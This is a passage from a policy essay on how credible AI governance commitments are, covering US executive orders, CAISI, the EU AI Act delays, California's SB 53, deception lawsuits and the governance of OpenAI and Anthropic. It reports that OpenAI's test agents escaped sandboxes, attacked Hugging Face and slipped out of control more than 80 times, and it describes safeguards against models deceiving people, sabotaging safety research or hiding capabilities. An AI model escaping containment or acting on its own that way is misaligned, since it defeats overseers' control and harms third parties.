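Trump revoked all of Biden's Order 14110. The revocation did not end a national emergency over malicious hacking, because a separate order had declared the emergency in 2015 and Order 14110 had only amended that earlier order. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that the emergency remained in effect.

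The AI Safety Institute survived with a new name and new tasks. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 3, 2025), Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but CAISI would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and look for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

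The new tasks the US Department of Commerce listed included assessing rival countries' AI for hidden vulnerabilities and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The list does not mention civil rights or privacy. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the announcement confirmed the administration's commitment to AI standards but shifted the emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

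Some work on harms to the public continues in the consortium of companies, universities and other organizations that advises NIST. The consortium also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium's six new task groups include one on risks and impacts and one on biases in generative tools. But NIST hasn't published records of what the consortium achieved before the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of its earlier work has continued.

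In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group ARI, MacKenzie says the institute's core mission continued because lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public supported it. This is plausible, although ARI wanted the mission to continue. A testing office also suited Trump's aims. Even an administration that cared only about foreign hackers and competition with China would want experts who could test Chinese models, and in 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The office's survival is therefore weak evidence that Biden's commitment restrained his successor.

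CAISI has survived, but it hasn't gained much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job in April 2026. CAISI then had only a minor role when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer also reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. That ban can't have been complete or permanent, since CAISI has posted its assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16.

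The office has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks for the office as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". In September, Trump had told the executive branch to adopt the new term.

Trump has also brought back some government scrutiny of new models. In June 2026, he ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks, as Crowell & Moring explain. Biden's order seems to have had little to do with this decision. The next president could cancel Trump's order just as easily.

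### The convention without ratifications

The United States has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe convention, like almost every other signatory. As of October 23, 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and only the EU had ratified.

The convention will take effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. The EU's ratification doesn't count toward those three, so the convention still needs at least four more, including at least three from member states. A signature without ratification is a weak signal, and the American one would have been weak even if Biden's party had stayed in power.

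The EU has gone furthest. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention on May 15, 2026. The convention lets each party choose how to address risks from private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's main obligations to them directly. The EU said it would do so through its AI Act, but two months later it postponed an important part of that law.

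### How the EU moved its own deadlines

The AI Act took effect on August 1, 2024, and phases in its duties over several years. Some of the heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. These were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade body. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI embedded in other products.

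The European Commission had first proposed a more conditional delay. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards or guidelines were ready, or 12 months after for AI in products, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The final law fixed those dates, so finishing the standards early would no longer bring the duties forward.

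Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around and for outsiders to check. But they also suggest that missing standards weren't the only reason for the delay. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the amendments were meant both to deal with problems in applying the Act and to reduce the regulatory burden.

The delay became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. Companies that had spent money to be ready in August probably did worse than those that had bet on a postponement, which could make them less willing to prepare for the next deadline. Suppose preparing on time costs a company 10 more than waiting, and being unprepared when the duties start would cost it 30. If the company expects a 20% chance of another delay, its expected loss from waiting is 24, so it should prepare. If it expects a 70% chance, the expected loss is 9, so it should wait.

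The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI but did not abolish them, which damages its credibility less than revoking an order would. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that August 2, 2026, remained the AI Act's general starting date. The same amendments added new prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A legislature that only wanted to escape its promises would have had little reason to add either. Receivers should trust the EU's dates less than before, but they have much less reason to doubt that the duties will eventually apply, unless the EU postpones them again.

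The EU procedure also gave more warning than Trump's action, which required only his signature. The Commission, the Parliament and the member states' governments all took part, and companies could follow the proposal for months.

| Commitment | Form | Who could undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Guidance | Any administration, by ignoring it | It never had legal force |
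| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Presidential order | The next president alone | Trump revoked it after 15 months |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office within NIST | The administration, by changing its tasks or leadership | It still tests models, under its third name |
| American signature of the convention, 2024 | Signature without ratification | Any administration, by not ratifying | The US has not ratified, and the convention isn't in force |
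| EU duties on high-risk AI, 2024 | Law | The Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal | Lawmakers postponed them to 2027 and 2028 |

A law would stop a Commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI, the American testing office. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has sponsored a bill to establish the office in law, and he thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But Transformer's account suggests that guaranteeing only the office's existence wouldn't be enough, because officials could still ignore its findings. Britain's institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet it has almost six times CAISI's funding and appears to have more influence within its government.

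### Did allies, firms or rivals react?

The convention's list of signatories shows little sign that allies changed course after January 2025, as some should have if they had treated the American commitments as essential. Only Montenegro signed between the opening day and the revocation, but ten more signed afterward, starting with Canada and Japan three weeks later. Either the American reversal didn't bother them or they had never counted on Washington, and signing requires so little of a government that the list can't show which.

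The international network of AI testing bodies that the United States founded in November 2024 has also continued. It has dropped "safety" from its name, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presents its work as measurement science. The other members seem to have accepted the US change of emphasis so that they could keep working with American experts.

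Companies have kept cooperating too. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release, and that the government had renegotiated its earlier agreements to match Lutnick's directions. Companies would want good relations with any administration, so their cooperation doesn't show how long they had expected Biden's policy to last.

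The EU's delay came after the American reversal, and the Trump administration had openly opposed foreign regulation of American technology. That pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the EU's official reasons were internal to Europe, and the unfinished standards would have been a problem under any American president.

There is even less evidence about rivals. No Chinese official seems to have said publicly that Beijing discounted Biden's Executive Order 14110 or changed its plans when Trump revoked it. The best evidence on firms would be records of the reports the order required from developers. If companies did the minimum from the start, or stopped reporting as soon as the order was revoked, that would suggest they had never expected it to last.

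## Does legal force make a promise more credible?

The EU's AI duties outlasted Biden's executive order on AI largely because they were law. Legal force can also make a company's own promise harder to abandon. A statute can require the company to follow its safety policy, a regulator can treat a broken public promise as deception, and a company can build a promise into its ownership and control structure. The clearest effect so far came from charity law, which helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control of its business. Fines matter less, because they are mostly small and a company can often avoid them by rewriting a promise or keeping it vague.

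### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Companies must explain in the framework how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

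SB 53 requires developers to have a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine that size wouldn't deter it from much. The law has to work mainly through customers and legislators, who would find a court's ruling harder to dismiss than a watchdog's complaint.

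SB 53 largely lets a company decide what its framework says. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the earlier example, a developer would lose 200 by openly breaking its promise to stop but only 30 by rewriting it beforehand. SB 53 increases the first loss but barely changes the second, so the developer would still rewrite the promise. The law does make it riskier to leave the promise in place and quietly ignore it.

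New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The penalty for a repeat violation can reach $3 million, which is still small for a leading developer, but the shorter deadline gives companies less time to decide how to present an incident.

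### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan, the framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

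OpenAI replied that the model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

That answer has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Anthropic had faced similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4 and added the safeguards anyway. Second, OpenAI offered its clarification only when it released the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents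 and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

If the wording really was unclear, OpenAI may not have broken the law, which punishes a company for departing from its framework, not for writing a poor one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case under SB 53 seems to have followed, so regulators still don't know how a court would treat a framework that its own author calls ambiguous.

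### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a promise, even one that no law required, because Congress has given it power to stop deceptive business practices. Under the agency's policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead.

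The FTC usually responds to a first offense with an order rather than a fine, but violating the order can be very expensive. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. This is a strong form of tying hands, although the penalty came only after seven years and a second round of violations.

Deception law suits privacy promises because customers care what happens to their own data. It would be harder to show that a promise to pause training influenced anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. Deception law is therefore likely to protect customers' expectations better than those of a rival company or a foreign government.

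On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC does not seem to have brought a case or said which promises, if any, it is examining.

States have moved faster. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its trade practices law, alleging among other things that the company had played down ChatGPT's dangerous errors (Fortune, 2026). Those claims concern a product that consumers use directly, so they make a fairly conventional deception case.

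### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a newer kind of suit, over how OpenAI trained and tested models before releasing them. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards, including close monitoring of its models and secure sandboxes (isolated environments for testing them).

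The state calls those assurances misleading. It alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

The case therefore relies on what OpenAI told the public, but the opening paragraphs rest on general assurances about testing and don't name a particular written commitment. They mention neither SB 53 nor the Preparedness Framework, and the caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that other statutes forbid, so the state could still invoke SB 53.

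The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, so a company that had never said anything about safety could face the same claim. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more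 than the penalties.

The figure of more than 80 incidents came out of a state investigation, which shows one advantage of legal force. But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A subpoena makes a breach more likely to come to light, though less so than an evaluator's access to internal records would.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Those reports count in OpenAI's favor, but neither they nor other labs' problems settle whether its earlier assurances were accurate. No court has ruled on the allegations.

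### How charity law constrained OpenAI

A company can also bind itself through its legal form. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its main duty is to humanity. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping this promise would be a major sacrifice, but the charter is a statement of principles that OpenAI wrote itself, and it gives outsiders no clear right to sue.

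OpenAI's nonprofit status has more legal force. A charity in California must use its assets for its charitable purpose, and the attorney general has the power and duty to enforce this rule. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations set out this reasoning in an April 2025 petition to the attorney general, published by the San Francisco Foundation, and accused OpenAI of having broken the rule for years.

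In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

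OpenAI was also facing Musk's lawsuit and criticism from former employees, so the attorneys general may not be the only reason it changed its plan. But they could have sued to block it, and OpenAI named them as a reason for the change. This case is better evidence of an effect than anything SB 53 has produced so far.

The two attorneys general accepted a revised plan in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the directors.

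OpenAI can still try to change these terms. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the structure was hurting its planned share sale. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has urged Bonta to revisit the agreement because it doubts that the Foundation is independent enough. An election could also weaken a promise that depends on an attorney general, because a successor may be less willing to enforce it.

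### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never had a nonprofit parent. It set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose some of its directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who helped design the trust, it is made up of experts in AI and ethics and gains the power over time to elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company.

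Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed in October, says the trust can elect and remove the directors who make up that majority. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Ordinary investors therefore cannot outvote the trust on its directors or the founders on most other matters.

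The trust's power is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic were about to release a dangerous model, the trustees could advise against it or replace directors, but they couldn't stop the release themselves. They are not publicly known to have blocked any decision. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the procedure required the board only to consult them.

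For years outsiders also couldn't tell how easily shareholders could get rid of the trust. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, said that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it on terms Anthropic hadn't published. A later reading of the company's founding document, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, suggested instead that the trust's special share would last until the trust itself chose to convert it.

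In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the certificate in force shortly before the listing and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Fortune had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. They could both be right, because the trust has a separate agreement that was not public, and loops inferred that any override mechanism must be there. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them.

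If he is right, Anthropic's staff have some control over the arrangement. That could make it more credible than a secret investor vote, since employees have been the group most willing to punish AI companies for broken promises. But they also own shares whose value may depend on the company moving quickly.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the directors | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The trust picks most, and the founders' votes normally decide the rest |
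| Who can change the arrangement | OpenAI, but changing its 2025 agreement with state officials needs their consent | Apparently the founders and employees together |
| Who outside management can enforce it | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Mainly the trust and shareholders |
| Cost of changing it | Public negotiations and a possible lawsuit | A vote, and criticism from staff and investors |

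Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting a public benefit corporation's purpose, which excludes the people an AI accident might hurt. OpenAI's structure has an advantage because it has an outside enforcer, even though Anthropic's board has had less public trouble. Anthropic's fallback is that directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone who didn't share the company's mission got hold of the trust's special share, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

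### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

Legal penalties may discourage careful companies from promising much. Suppose a specific promise would earn a company trust worth 10, but even a careful company would accidentally break it 10% of the time. If the loss from a breach is 50, the expected loss is 5 and the promise is worth making. If the law raises the loss from a breach to 150, the expected loss is 15, and the company is better off making a vague promise or none.

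The history of the frameworks is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It could then set voluntary goals without necessarily making them duties under the compliance framework. Less than two months into 2026, it withdrew the promise to pause from the voluntary policy too.

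But Anthropic did not cite legal liability as a reason for that withdrawal, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, before California passed the law. Companies were already weakening their promises for competitive reasons. Nobody seems to have compared the wording of all the frameworks before and after January 2026. Such a study could count how many firm duties became recommendations and check whether companies not covered by SB 53 made the same changes.

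Statements that investors can sue over offer a better clue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The evaluators were also the only step that Amodei's September essay had committed Anthropic to taking alone, so the prospectus wasn't a retreat. But in the document that carried the most legal risk, the company reported a delay in training its next model and, on this reading, didn't promise any further delays.

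Companies can also get into legal trouble by being candid about danger. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings against them, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity.

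If courts accept this kind of argument, companies may publish fewer warnings and less frank system cards. Securities law gives listed companies the opposite incentive, because investors can sue if a prospectus omits a serious risk. The groups also cite Anthropic's amended prospectus, which warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Companies have also tried to influence which promises count as legal compliance. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI (OpenAI, 2025). This would have saved companies from proving the same thing several times. But the CAISI agreements are voluntary, so California would have been replacing an enforceable promise with one it couldn't enforce.

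### Who signed the EU code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on companies whether or not they sign. Signing gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies, which it would otherwise have to show by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

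Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

The companies that refused binding promises were not those with the weakest safety records. Meta refused to sign but did better in the AI Safety Index than Mistral, which signed every chapter, and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter and later received an overall grade of F. Mistral also never published the framework it promised at Seoul. Copyright lawsuits, the cost of paperwork and relations with Brussels probably explain this pattern better than concern for safety does, so a regulator should infer little about a company's safety from its signature.

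### When everyone has to comply

A critic of compulsory rules could go further and argue that they destroy the signal. If the law forces every company to publish a framework, careful and careless companies will both have one, and observers can't use it to tell them apart. In the earlier example of a hard promise, if every firm were forced to keep it, seeing a firm do so would leave the regulator's estimate at 40% instead of raising it to 86%.

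But a law would get far more firms to keep the promise. Of 100 firms, 42 kept it voluntarily, and 90 would keep it if the law made uncommitted firms comply as often as committed ones. If the promise is to test whether models can help people make biological weapons, the public is probably better off with 90 firms testing than with 42 testing and a clearer idea of which firms are careful.

The objection also applies less to SB 53 than to a uniform standard, because each company writes its own framework. One company could commit to halting training if a model reaches a specific test score, while another says only that it will "consider appropriate measures". The attorney general could enforce the first promise more easily, so a careless company would have more reason to avoid making it. But the penalty is $1 million per violation and companies can rewrite their frameworks, so even a careless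 company could afford to make the same promise. California could make such a promise more informative by raising the penalty and requiring a company to wait, say, six months before a weaker version took effect.
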